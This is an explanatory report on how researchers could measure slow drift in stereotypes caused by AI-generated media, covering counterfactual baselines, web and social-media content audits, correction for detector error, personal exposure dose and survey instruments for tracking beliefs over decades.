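# Measuring Slow Changes in Stereotypes and Beliefs Caused by AI-Generated Media

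## What counts as a slow change in belief, and why it is hard to see

A stereotype is a belief that links a social group with a trait, a role or a behaviour. One example is the belief that software developers are men. Women made up 20.3% of the 2.25 million software developers in the US in 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. Someone who guesses that eight in ten developers are men is about right, and someone who guesses nineteen in twenty is exaggerating. Someone who thinks women are unsuited to the work believes something no headcount could support. All three beliefs are stereotypes, accurate or not, because each links a group with a role.

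Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered. A blogger who types "programmer" into an image generator to illustrate an article about coding will probably get a picture of a man. In the four versions of the open-source generator Stable Diffusion tested in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), men made up 97 to 100% of the programmers. One such picture will not change anybody's mind by an amount that a survey could detect. The concern is that very large numbers of them, over ten or twenty years, could cause what researchers call belief drift, a gradual change in the average or the spread of a belief across a population that is too slow to notice from month to month.

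### What researchers would have to measure

The obvious approach is to ask people what they think of developers, ask again in ten years, and put the difference down to AI. But that difference would contain everything else that happened in the decade, such as more women taking computing degrees or a change in who gets hired. It would also charge AI with effects that older media would have had anyway. A better definition of the effect compares two versions of the same moment:

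effect at time *t* = B₁(*t*) − B₀(*t*)

Here B₁ is the belief the population holds, and B₀ is the belief it would hold if synthetic content had not displaced human-made content. Nobody can survey B₀ because it is counterfactual. Each research method in this field estimates B₀ from something that did happen.

The measured effect of AI images depends on what they are compared with, which is easy to overlook. Suppose that 80 of every 100 stock photos of developers show men, and a website owner replaces them with AI images. If 80 in 100 of the AI images also show men, the switch adds almost nothing to the skew readers already saw, however stereotyped the images look. If 98 in 100 show men, it adds 18 images of men per hundred. An auditor who compares AI images with an even split or with the workforce is testing whether they are fair or accurate, which is also worth knowing but doesn't show what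 the switch added.

Researchers therefore need to know what the human-made pictures showed, which varied widely by platform. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019) compared pictures of four occupations on several platforms with labour statistics. The stock-photo agency Shutterstock generally showed more women than the statistics would suggest, by a margin of 5 to 20%, except among librarians. Wikipedia showed far fewer. So the same AI picture of a male programmer would make a large difference if it replaced a Shutterstock photo but little if it replaced one from Wikipedia. These figures predate the spread of image generators, and photographers' habits may have changed since.

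Some AI images displace human-made ones, while others add to the total. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studied a large stock-image site that began to admit labelled AI images in December 2022 but barred them from some markets, which served as a comparison group. According to the latest results, in the Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), total sales rose by 82% while sales of images made without AI fell by 28%. So a site that would have sold 100 images sold about 182, of which 72 were human-made and 110 were AI-generated. This implies that roughly a quarter of the AI sales replaced sales of human-made images and the rest were additional. Displacement also happens outside commercial stock photography. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* found that illustrators on Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, posted significantly less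 after the launch of a prominent image generator.

For the extra sales, it is hard to say what the buyer would have used instead. The buyer might have gone to a rival site or published the article without a picture. If the article would have had no picture, even an AI image that only repeats the skew in stock photos increases exposure, which is how much of a given kind of content a person sees, as distinct from how much exists. A repeated skew therefore adds little only to the extent that AI images take the place of other pictures.

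### Three forms of drift

The easiest slow change to picture is a shift in the average belief. For example, adults might guess, on average, that 80% of developers are men, and ten years later guess 84%. If they would still have guessed 80% without synthetic media, its effect is four percentage points. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) uses a simulation to show how a small push might grow into such a shift. Simulated users on a network influence one another's opinions about abortion, and some adopt an AI tool that tilts what they write slightly to one side. The researchers can get the counterfactual by running the same network with no adopters. When 60% of users adopted the tool, the long-run average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the tool's average one-off bias. The shift was strongest where opinion was almost evenly divided and the tool favoured the minority,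 and it weakened as users became more stubborn. The simulation takes stubbornness as an input, so it cannot show how stubborn real people are in their beliefs about developers or any other group.

A population's beliefs can also become more alike while their average stays the same. If half the population guesses 70% and half guesses 90%, and later everyone guesses 80%, the mean is still 80%, and a researcher who looks only at means will report no change. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism for this. A language model learns from what people tell it and gives them back a blend of their opinions. Each person treats the answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinion, and so counts the same evidence twice. The model then learns from these more confident opinions, and the cycle repeats.

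Their mathematical version has one AI system and N − 1 people. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. When (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group converges on a false value. Otherwise, it eventually converges on the true one. With a hundred people, the group converges on a false value if both weights are a little above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation with a hundred AI agents in place of people. In one run, opinions that started in two clusters had merged into a single tight one after 200 rounds. The evidence from real use is thinner. In a large set of chat logs, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped after the release of some new GPT versions, though it rose in some cases. This variety is also an indirect measure of belief, because people can change what they ask a chatbot about without changing what they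 believe.

The slow change most likely to escape notice is a belief that stays the same when it would otherwise have changed. Suppose women's share of developer jobs climbs steadily, and that with up-to-date photographs, people's average guess of the share of developers who are men would have fallen from 80% to 70%. Image generators trained on older pictures keep showing developers as men, and the average guess stays at 80%. Surveys would show a flat line, which most readers would take for no effect, even though the images kept the guess ten points higher than it would have been.

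### Two measures and how they can mislead

Studies in this field report their results mostly in two units. One is the correlation, r, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures go together. Suppose five people see synthetic images for one, two, three, four and five hours a week, and guess, respectively, that 70, 80, 75, 85 and 90% of developers are men. The guesses rise with the hours except for one drop, and r is 0.9. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, here 81%. At an r of 0.1, it would be 1%.

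A high correlation (r) can hide an exaggeration, because r measures whether two quantities rise and fall together and ignores a constant gap between them. Across some 75 professions, *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found an r of .87 between men's share of the workforce and their share of AI-generated images. If a generator added ten percentage points to the share of men in every profession, r would not change. The same study found that image generators exaggerated the male skew of stereotypically male professions.

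The standardised difference, d, is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If people who have just looked at AI images guess 82% on average, people who have looked at other images guess 80%, and the standard deviation is 10 points, then d is 0.2. The average person in the first group then guesses higher than about 58% of the second group.

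Neither number shows what caused what. A confounder is a third factor that affects both exposure and belief, which can make them look causally linked. People who work in technology may see more AI images than others and may also have spent years in offices full of men, so their guesses would be high even if image generators did not exist. In reverse causation, belief affects exposure. *Media Stereotypes*, Dixon's review of research mostly on American television and news, notes that people who identify strongly with their own group may avoid programmes in which that group is portrayed less favourably. Synthetic media make this problem worse because users can request the content they want. A person who already thinks of developers as men may ask for "a man at a keyboard", and if a researcher later counts the pictures of male developers this person has seen, the count will reflect the stereotype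 the person already held.

### Why the change is hard to see

Even a fast change in a society's beliefs is small in any one year. In 1.4 million online tests that volunteers took between 2007 and 2018, the stereotypes that tie men to careers and science, and women to family and the arts, lost between 13 and 19% of their original strength, according to psychologist Tessa Charlesworth's account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. That is between 1 and 1.6% of the starting level a year from all causes together, and synthetic media could account for only part of any comparable change. In a 1946 opinion poll, almost two thirds of Americans saw a difference in intelligence between men and women, and by 2018 only about one in seven did, according to the University of Bern's *Intercultural knowledge*. This very large change averages about 0.7 percentage points a year. Two polls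 of 1,000 people each have to differ by more than four points before chance stops being a likely explanation. To have a good chance of detecting a 0.7-point change from one year to the next, each poll would need something like 80,000 people.

Repeated cross-sections, surveys that put the same questions to a fresh sample each time, get round this by measuring change over many years. Experimenters get round it by concentrating the exposure into a few minutes, and they find sizeable effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions shifted by 17 percentage points after they talked with an AI system, and by 9 after they talked with other people. Such results show that AI content can change beliefs, but they do not give a yearly rate, and a belief about a trivia answer is probably easier to change than a picture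 of who writes software. Dixon separates priming, in which a single exposure activates a link already in the mind and affects the next judgement, from cultivation, in which repeated exposure shapes people's picture of the world over the long term. Drift belongs with cultivation. Panels, which question the same people several times, come closer to measuring it and can also show whether exposure or belief changed first, which helps in testing for reverse causation. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) calls longitudinal studies of media effects rare and complex, but says that, together with research on repetition, they support the idea of long-term influence.

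Slow changes are also hard to see because nearly everyone is exposed. Journalists, bloggers and businesses buy stock images, so people who have never opened an AI tool still see what the tools produce. Suppose that synthetic media have moved heavy viewers' guesses by three points and light viewers' by two. Comparing the two groups would show a one-point difference and miss the two points they share. Conversation spreads the effect further, as in the abortion simulation, where the AI's adopters also shifted other users' opinions. Content audits help because they measure how much synthetic material different people see. Natural experiments help more because they use a period when an event outside the researchers' control has exposed some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. That period is short, and researchers who have not recorded beliefs before it starts cannot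 do so afterward.

Beliefs about social groups were also changing long before image generators existed, and not all in the same direction. *Gender stereotypes have changed*, a meta-analysis of 16 national US polls with 30,093 adults between 1946 and 2018, found that belief in the equal competence of women and men rose. Over the same period, women's perceived advantage in traits such as affection grew, while men's perceived advantage in traits such as ambition did not change. Each belief therefore needs its own B₀. A natural way to get one is to extend the old trend forward, which worked well for a time. *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes IV* (Charlesworth and Banaji, 2022) found that American attitudes to several social groups between 2017 and 2020 largely followed the trends projected from 2007–2016 data.

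The old forecast stopped working after 2020. Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, analysed tests from 2.5 million Americans between 2021 and 2024 and found that the long decline in bias on race, sexuality and several other topics had stalled or reversed. The study measured attitudes, meaning how favourably people feel towards a group, and did not cover gender stereotypes. An analyst who had used the old forecast as B₀ would have found bias rising just as AI images entered the market, and could easily have blamed the images. Charlesworth and colleagues think the likelier explanation is political and social events and what public figures were saying. The timing fits that explanation better, since the stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied did not admit AI images until December 2022. Long-term trend data are essential for showing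 that a belief has departed from its earlier trend, but they cannot show why. To investigate the cause, researchers can use a difference-in-differences estimate, which subtracts the change in an unexposed group from the change in an exposed one and so removes the effects of whatever happened to both. This method requires an unexposed group, and fewer people remain unexposed each year.

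## Content audits: how much synthetic media people see and what it shows

To compare people who see a lot of synthetic media with people who see little, researchers need to know how much each person sees. Content audits, which are systematic counts of what a set of media contains, supply part of the answer. Their results are easy to misread because "the amount of AI content" can mean the amount produced, the amount online, the amount viewed, or the amount of skewed content viewed. Suppose a blogger generates a hundred pictures of programmers and publishes three, one of which gets a thousand views while the others get none. A hundred pictures were produced, three are online, and one was viewed a thousand times. Whether those views were of skewed content depends on what the picture shows and what readers would have seen in its place.

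The number of synthetic videos produced is a poor guide to how many people see. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimated that text-to-video services will produce between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos in 2026, about 3.8 billion of them from Grok Imagine. They recorded the public feed of OpenAI's video generator Sora for 54 days and the counter on the homepage of the video company HeyGen for 90, then added the totals that six other providers had published. Many of these videos probably never left the account of the person who made them, and those that do spread get very uneven audiences. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected deepfakes, meaning generated or altered images and videos that a viewer could take for genuine, from four social media platforms. The median deepfake had 160,000 views and the mean was 8 million, so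 a few posts accounted for most of the viewing.

### Text on the web

The best evidence on online content concerns text, because researchers can use Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that copies much of the public web about once a month. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors over 5.1 million pages from 71 of its snapshots, the earliest from January 2019. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or revised. The share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, so such figures go out of date within months.

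AI text was more common on obscure sites. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, which scores a site highly if many other high-scoring sites link to it. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, and on 27.5% in the bottom tier, which consists largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The top tier holds about 4% of pages, but someone who followed links at random would spend about 30% of the time there. A page that someone reads is therefore probably less likely to contain AI text than a page picked at random from the web. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in summer 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9%, mostly in small local outlets.

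A second team used the same archive and reported a much lower figure. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 for the Pew Research Center, and their detector flagged 10% of them. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it flagged 35%. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 10% or the 24%, which cover pages of any age, including those too old for a chatbot to have written. It is also based only on pages that carry a publication date in their code. According to the report's methodology, only 10 to 15% of pages do, and they are not a random subset of the web.

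The gap between 10% and 24% is harder to explain, and it widens when the comparison is limited to English pages. Pew's 10% comes from English pages only, whereas Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English.

Some of that gap probably comes from which pages each team counted. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42% of what Common Crawl had captured. Pew's methodology mentions no minimum, so its sample probably includes many login screens and short listings, where a detector has little to find. Both teams used Open Pangram, a free model from the detection company Pangram, but at different settings. At Pew's setting, it flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, when hardly any AI text existed. At the setting Visokay and colleagues chose, it flagged 4.5% of English-only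 pages from before 2022. A stricter setting produces fewer false alarms but misses more AI text. Finally, Pew reported the share of pages the detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected that share for the detector's mistakes.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector makes two kinds of mistake, and two numbers describe them. Sensitivity is the share of AI-written pages that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of human-written pages that it leaves alone. The pages it flags are a mixture of AI pages it caught and human pages it accused wrongly:

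flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 10% of pages, the true share of pages containing AI text is (0.10 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.09 / 0.59, which is about 15%. Of 1,000 pages, about 153 would contain AI text. The detector would catch 60% of those, or about 92, and wrongly flag 1% of the other 847, or about 8, for a total of 100.

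The correction can therefore raise Pew's 10% to about 15%, but it cannot plausibly raise it to 33%. With a specificity of 0.99, reaching 33% would require a sensitivity of about 0.28, meaning the detector would miss about seven in ten AI pages. In the English benchmark tests that Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram missed about a third at worst. Pew's stricter setting would miss more, but probably not twice as many, so the rest of the gap presumably comes from the choice of pages.

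The formula can also lower an estimate sharply. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022, almost all of them wrongly. Visokay and colleagues think site templates triggered the detector. Suppose it flagged 30% of current bilingual pages, with a sensitivity of 0.725. The true share would be 0.015 / 0.44, or about 3%, and the raw figure would be nearly nine times as high.

Specificity is easier to measure than sensitivity, because old web pages supply millions of texts that people almost certainly wrote. Nobody has a large set of current web pages known to contain AI text, so Visokay and colleagues took their sensitivity figures from benchmark collections, some of which consist of output from 2023 models. For English text written entirely by AI, they used a sensitivity of about 0.725. For other languages, the only suitable benchmark gave 0.363. The result depends heavily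 on these values. In the simple formula, an estimate of 33% for English pages would fall to about 26% if the detector's true sensitivity were 0.9, and would rise to about 40% if it were 0.6. The published margin for the overall figure, 22.9 to 24.4%, allows for some of this uncertainty but is probably too narrow.

Visokay and colleagues included a second detector, Binoculars, as an independent check. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a detector that does no better than chance, and the formula then gives no answer. They found that this value was close to zero for Binoculars on real web pages, although it had done much better on benchmarks. Visokay and colleagues' estimate therefore depends mainly on Open Pangram, as Pew's does. If Pangram's detector consistently misses some kinds of AI-generated text, both estimates share that error.

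### Labels on images and video

Common Crawl leaves out most of social media, where people see much of their AI-made video, so researchers studying social media have often relied on the labels that platforms attach to AI content. Labels, like detectors, can miss some of that content. Rijsbosch and colleagues, at the universities of Maastricht and St. Gallen, tested the labels on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August and September 2026. They collected 10,722 posts by searching for keywords, most of them about politics, security and similar subjects, such as "flood" and "war". They examined 500 of the posts by eye, including 400 from the political and security keywords. Among those 400, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which platforms had labelled 14, or 33%. With so few deepfakes, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%.

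In a more controlled test, the team used ten AI tools to generate 17 pictures and clips of a person walking down a street, then posted them to the four platforms, for a total of 59 uploads. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of them (61%), even though 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks of their AI origin. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 and X labelled 7 of 17. A higher rate is to be expected in this test because the files came straight from the generator, whereas people who post deceptive videos can strip out the marks first.

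Label counts can therefore be a misleading measure of exposure. Among posts found with the political and security keywords, 19% carried an AI label on Instagram and 1% on X. Some of that difference must come from X's weaker labelling. Comparisons over time have the same problem. On YouTube, the labelled share jumped for videos uploaded in the third quarter of 2026, soon after the company introduced a new detection system. On a chart, this would look like a surge in AI video. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has required AI providers to mark their output since August 2026, may cause similar jumps.

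The audit measured the labels against expert judgement, which also has errors. Five posts carried the platform's AI label even though the coders had found no clear sign of AI. The 43 deepfakes are only those that trained people could spot, and nobody knows how often platforms label the ones they missed.

An earlier audit by the organisation AI Forensics, summarised by Rijsbosch and colleagues, estimated how common AI content is rather than how often platforms label it. In June 2025 it found AI-generated material in about a quarter of the top search results for ordinary hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. However, search results are only one route to content, and most people on these platforms watch a recommended feed.

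### What people actually see

Companies have published figures for feeds, and these have attracted far more attention than the academic audits. According to The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*, the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new TikTok account in May 2026 and classed 294 of the first 500 videos, or 59%, as "AI slop". This is weak evidence about what people see, because it comes from one account on one platform, and a new account's feed is not yet based on its user's viewing history. Kapwing's staff classified the videos by hand, and their definition of slop included low-quality compilations with AI scripts and voices as well as AI visuals. The company also has a commercial interest in human-made video. The results for separate categories are more useful, because they suggest how widely exposure could vary between people. Kapwing classed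 57% of children's videos as slop, but under 2% in fitness, music and fashion.

Academic researchers also use test accounts, usually run by scripts that imitate a person's viewing. These accounts can show what a recommendation system is able to serve. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) warns that its results are upper bounds and do not estimate what real users see.

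Pangram's browser extension records the posts people actually see, which a web archive cannot do. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that the company analysed about a million posts that the extension's users had scrolled past over two months. About 40% of the LinkedIn posts longer than 250 words were entirely AI-written. However, these users chose to install an AI detector and agreed to share their data, and Pangram sells the detector that produced the figures. Its chief executive argues that the true numbers are higher, because people who install a detector tend to avoid AI content. It is equally plausible that people install one because AI posts fill their feeds, so the bias could go either way, and the data are not enough to tell which.

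A better design logs the browsing of a random sample of people. Pew Research Center (2025) did this for a different purpose, to find out how often people come across material about AI. It examined 2.5 million page visits that 900 US adults made in March 2025, about 90 a day each. The polling company Ipsos recruited them from a panel it builds by sampling home addresses, and its logs recorded each page's address and the time and length of each visit. A research team could download every page in such logs, run a detector, correct for its errors and weight the result by reading time. That would give the share of viewed text that is synthetic, which no archive can supply. The method works less well for social media, because a feed's address does not show which posts appeared in it.

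To measure what videos people see, researchers can ask them for their viewing histories. For *SILC* (2026), a study of how to deliver short videos more efficiently, 100 TikTok users each gave researchers their history for $15. They had watched an average of 332 videos a day. The team could retrieve details for only 2.65 million of the 3.9 million different videos, partly because users or the platform had since removed some, so researchers need to collect such data promptly. If platforms remove AI spam more often than other videos, an audit of old histories will undercount it.

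Asking people what they see costs much less than logging it, but the answers are unreliable. Someone who watches 332 videos a day has to estimate, and will round and forget. People also cannot report AI content they did not recognise. Even coders who study AI images professionally missed some in the Maastricht and St. Gallen audit, and an ordinary viewer gives each post only a second or two. People can answer questions about content that has a clear heading. In February 2026, 60% of US adults told Pew Research Center that they ever read the AI summaries above search results, though that figure includes both people who read one a month and people who read twenty a day.

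Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, used language models to simulate survey respondents and asked them the vaguer question of how often, in the past 30 days, they had come across content that AI had created or substantially changed. Simulated respondents who knew little about AI doubted that they could spot such content and answered "rarely", while those who knew more answered "often". A simulation cannot show how real people would answer, but the question is flawed because it measures knowledge of AI along with exposure to it.

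This flaw could produce a false result in a study of stereotypes. Random errors in reported exposure usually weaken its correlation with beliefs, so a real effect looks smaller than it is. But an error that depends on people's knowledge of AI can create a correlation where there is no effect. For example, technology workers' jobs already shape their picture of developers, and they would also report more exposure because they recognise more AI content.

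### What the content shows about social groups

To measure skew, auditors usually run a prompt that doesn't mention gender, such as "a photo of a programmer", through an image generator many times and compare the share of men in the results with labour statistics. Gupta and Brown did this for 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, and men appeared in 76% of the 8,000 images. The share rose to 81% in the second-newest version, which is among the most widely used, then fell to 70% in the newest. Men were also overrepresented in occupations where most workers are women. About 74% of US teachers are women, but women made up only 17% of the teachers in one version's images.

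Commercial systems from 2025 show a milder form of the same pattern. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, whose author works for a company that sells evaluation tools, compared images from 13 systems with US labour data:

| Type of profession | Men in the workforce | Men in the AI images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% | +11.9 points |
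| No strong stereotype | 49.8% | 68.3% | +18.5 points |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% | +5.5 points |

Only the first row fits the paper's description of this as amplifying occupational stereotypes. If the systems had exaggerated every stereotype, men's share of the images would have fallen below 17% in stereotypically female professions, but it rose. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a shift, which adds members of one group across all occupations, from exaggeration, which pushes each occupation further in the direction it already leans. A shift towards men could lead people to overestimate the number of men in both software and nursing, while exaggeration would raise their guess for software and lower it for nursing. A survey only about developers could not distinguish the two.

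The gender balance also differs widely between generators. Among the 13 systems, men's share ranged from 47% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73% for Recraft V3, although with about 75 images per system each figure could be off by around 11 points. In spring 2024, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025), in *The Digital Mirror*, gave two generators the same list of occupations from Finnish labour statistics. Women appeared in 13% of the usable images from OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and in 53% of those from its competitor Ideogram. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for "a person" or "someone", without naming an occupation. More than 96% of the images from both showed white people, but Gemini produced mostly women and GPT Image mostly men.

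The wording of a prompt also affects who appears in the image. According to *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), the image generator Midjourney showed a man 82% of the time when the prompt named an occupation, and 66% of the time when it described the work instead.

Text generators can instead overrepresent women in a mostly male job. Van der Linden and colleagues had four language models write more than 1.5 million short profiles of workers in 41 occupations. Women made up 85% of the software developers in Gemini 2.5's profiles, but they hold 20% of US software developer jobs in the labour data the study used. The researchers link this to Google's efforts to make the model's output more diverse. Someone who reads a lot of Gemini's text could therefore overestimate the share of developers who are women. Despite Google's efforts, the model still stereotyped housekeepers, describing 99.9% of them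 as Hispanic.

The profiles also varied very little. In a typical occupation, two of the four models gave every worker the same gender. This matters for one form of belief drift, in which people's guesses become more alike. A thousand people who each ask a colleague to describe a typical chemist will hear about both men and women, but if they all ask the same chatbot, they may all read about a woman.

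Counting men and women misses some of what pictures convey. In the Ideogram images that Leppälampi and colleagues coded, 75% of the women were smiling, compared with 33% of the men, who more often looked focused on their work. A generator could show equal numbers of male and female surgeons and still present the women as friendly and the men as competent. Few audits code facial expressions, because they are harder to score than gender.

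These audits test what a generator produces from a plain prompt, which differs from what people end up seeing. A user who asks for a programmer gets several pictures and publishes one, perhaps after rewriting the prompt. Someone illustrating an article about women in computing will ask for a woman. Audits also become outdated quickly. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) compared Sora's videos of various occupations with 2024 workforce figures, and OpenAI closed the Sora app a few months later. To measure the skew in what people see, researchers would have to extract the images from logs of people's feeds and code them.

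### A formula for personal dose

For one person and one stereotype, the pieces fit together as

dose = viewing time × synthetic share × skew beyond the displaced content

Viewing time means time spent on content that shows the stereotyped group. The synthetic share is the proportion of that content that AI made or substantially altered. The last term is the share of the synthetic content that fits the stereotype, minus the same share for the content it replaced. The replaced content was often skewed too. Van der Linden and colleagues note that earlier audits found women underrepresented in Google's image search results.

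Suppose someone spends 40 hours a year looking at pictures and videos of software developers, and a quarter of that time goes to synthetic content. Men make up 98% of the developers in the synthetic content and 80% in the content it replaced. The dose is 40 × 0.25 × 0.18, or 1.8 hours, because this person now spends 33.8 hours a year looking at male developers and would have spent 32 without AI. A generator that almost never shows a woman therefore raises the male share of what this person sees by only 4.5 points, from 80% to 84.5%.

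An error in any of the three terms causes a proportional error in the dose. If the synthetic share is 10% rather than 25%, the dose falls to 0.72 hours. The dose can also be negative, meaning that the exposure works against the stereotype. If the synthetic content had the same gender mix as Gemini's written profiles, with 15% men, the dose would be 40 × 0.25 × (0.15 − 0.80) = −6.5 hours. The formula also assumes that each synthetic item replaced another item about the same group, so it leaves out the extra exposure from AI pictures that replaced nothing.

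Researchers cannot get the average dose by multiplying population averages. Suppose one person spends 60 hours a year on content about developers, 40% of it synthetic, and another spends 20 hours, 10% of it synthetic. The averages are 40 hours and 25%, which multiply to 10 hours of synthetic content. The true average is 13 hours, because the heavier viewer also has the more synthetic feed. The error can grow if the synthetic content is also more skewed in some feeds than in others. Researchers therefore need to measure hours, synthetic share and skew from the same people's logs.

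## Belief surveys and trend data: measuring stereotypes over decades

Besides measuring people's exposure to skewed content, researchers need to know what those people believed before the exposure began, and they need survey questions that give comparable answers ten or twenty years apart. American pollsters have asked about gender stereotypes since the 1940s. The record is patchy, but it shows how fast these beliefs changed before image generators existed.

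### Five ways to measure a stereotype

The simplest instrument asks people to estimate a fact about the world, such as "What share of engineers are women?" Answers can be compared directly with content audits, for example by setting an auditor's finding that 98% of generated programmers are men against a respondent's guess of 85%. The main weakness is that people tend to overestimate small percentages and underestimate large ones on almost any subject. Someone who guesses that 30% of developers are women, when the figure is 20%, may only be showing this general tendency. Because the tendency probably changes little over time, a change in the average guess is more trustworthy than its level.

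Guesses are also noisy. Researchers usually measure noise with test-retest reliability, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions when nothing relevant has happened in between. A value of 1 means everyone keeps their place in the ranking, and 0 means the first score does not help predict the second. There is no standard reliability figure for factual estimates because research teams tend to write their own questions.

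Agreement scales measure how far a person accepts a statement, such as that men are better suited to engineering than women, which a headcount cannot measure. When people answer the same scale twice, a month or two apart, their answers typically correlate at around 0.75, the highest of any instrument here. But the scales record what people are willing to say, so if agreeing becomes embarrassing, agreement will fall even among people whose beliefs have not changed.

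The Implicit Association Test (IAT) tries to get round this by timing people instead of asking them. In the version on gender and careers, a person sorts names and words as fast as possible with two keys. In one round, men's names and career words share a key, and women's names and family words share the other. In another round, women's names go with career words. Someone who strongly associates men with careers will be slower in the second arrangement. The score is

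D = (average time in the counter-stereotypical round − average time in the stereotypical round) / standard deviation of all the person's times

If the averages are 800 and 700 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 250, D is 0.4. Dividing by each person's own standard deviation keeps people from getting large scores just because they sort slowly or erratically.

Published estimates of the IAT's test-retest reliability cluster around 0.5, so a single score is a poor measure of an individual. Psychologists also disagree about what the test measures. In the American data that Charlesworth and colleagues analysed, people's IAT scores and their stated preferences correlated at 0.45 for sexuality but only 0.12 for age. For example, a person can sort old faces faster with bad words than with good ones and sincerely report no preference between young and old people.

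Choice tasks come closer to behaviour because they measure whether a stereotype changes a decision. Respondents pick between two invented job applicants or election candidates whose sex, age and experience the researchers have assigned at random. The effect of sex is the difference in how often male and female profiles are chosen. However, people who see the same pair twice choose the same profile only about three times in four, compared with half the time if they chose at random. The choice is also hypothetical, so a bad one has no consequences.

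Researchers can also measure associations in large bodies of text instead of surveying people. A common method represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, then checks whether "engineer" is closer to "he" or "she". This works even for decades without polls. The method is reliable, since the same archive gives nearly the same result each time, but it measures what people published, which depends on who could publish. Generative AI adds a worse problem. If about 24% of web pages contain AI-written or AI-revised text, as Visokay and colleagues estimated, an archive of recent web text mixes evidence of people's beliefs with the AI-generated text whose effect on those beliefs researchers want to measure.

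How much unreliability matters depends on the question. In a study that correlates individuals' exposure with their beliefs, it shrinks the result:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of exposure × reliability of belief)

If two measures each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.10 between them will appear as 0.05. Low reliability matters far less in a trend, because random errors cancel out in the average. With 100,000 people and a standard deviation of 0.45, the mean score is accurate to within about 0.003. Charlesworth and colleagues therefore defend the IAT as a measure of populations, while conceding that its use for ranking individuals is still disputed.

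### What makes answers comparable across years

Errors that don't cancel out can distort a trend, especially if they change from year to year. The most obvious cause is a change to the wording or to the test itself. The body-weight IAT showed people faces until April 2010 and body silhouettes afterwards. Charlesworth and colleagues combined the data from both periods because average scores were similar around the switch. In 2023 the skin-tone test was split into four more specific tests, so they used only data from the original version, which far fewer people were still taking.

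Survey mode (in person, by phone or online) matters almost as much. People tend to give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer. Suppose 25% of respondents agree with a stereotype when an interviewer asks and 30% agree on a website. If half the sample moves online, agreement will rise to 27.5% even though no beliefs have changed. The General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about gender roles since the 1970s, relied mainly on face-to-face interviews until its 2021 round, which was mostly online because of the pandemic. Later rounds have mixed the two modes. One of the best American series therefore has a break right before image generators arrived. The remedy is to run the old and new modes side by side for at least one round and measure the gap.

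Even identical words in an identical mode can drift in meaning. Measurement invariance is the requirement that two people with the same underlying belief have the same chance of giving each answer, whatever year it is. Statisticians test it with several questions about one belief:

answer to question *j* = starting level*ⱼ* + strength*ⱼ* × belief + error

Researchers use a model to estimate, for each year, how strongly the answers to each question track the belief and what answer to expect at a fixed level of that belief. They then force both to be equal across years and check whether the model fits much worse. If the first is equal across years, the questions still track the same belief, but comparing averages requires the second to be equal too. Suppose that between 2015 and 2030, average answers to two of three questions about men and technical work stay the same, while agreement that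 "men make better engineers" rises by half a point. People have probably started to interpret the third question differently, perhaps because "engineer" now brings to mind people who build AI systems. Researchers who had asked only that question would have concluded that the stereotype was rising.

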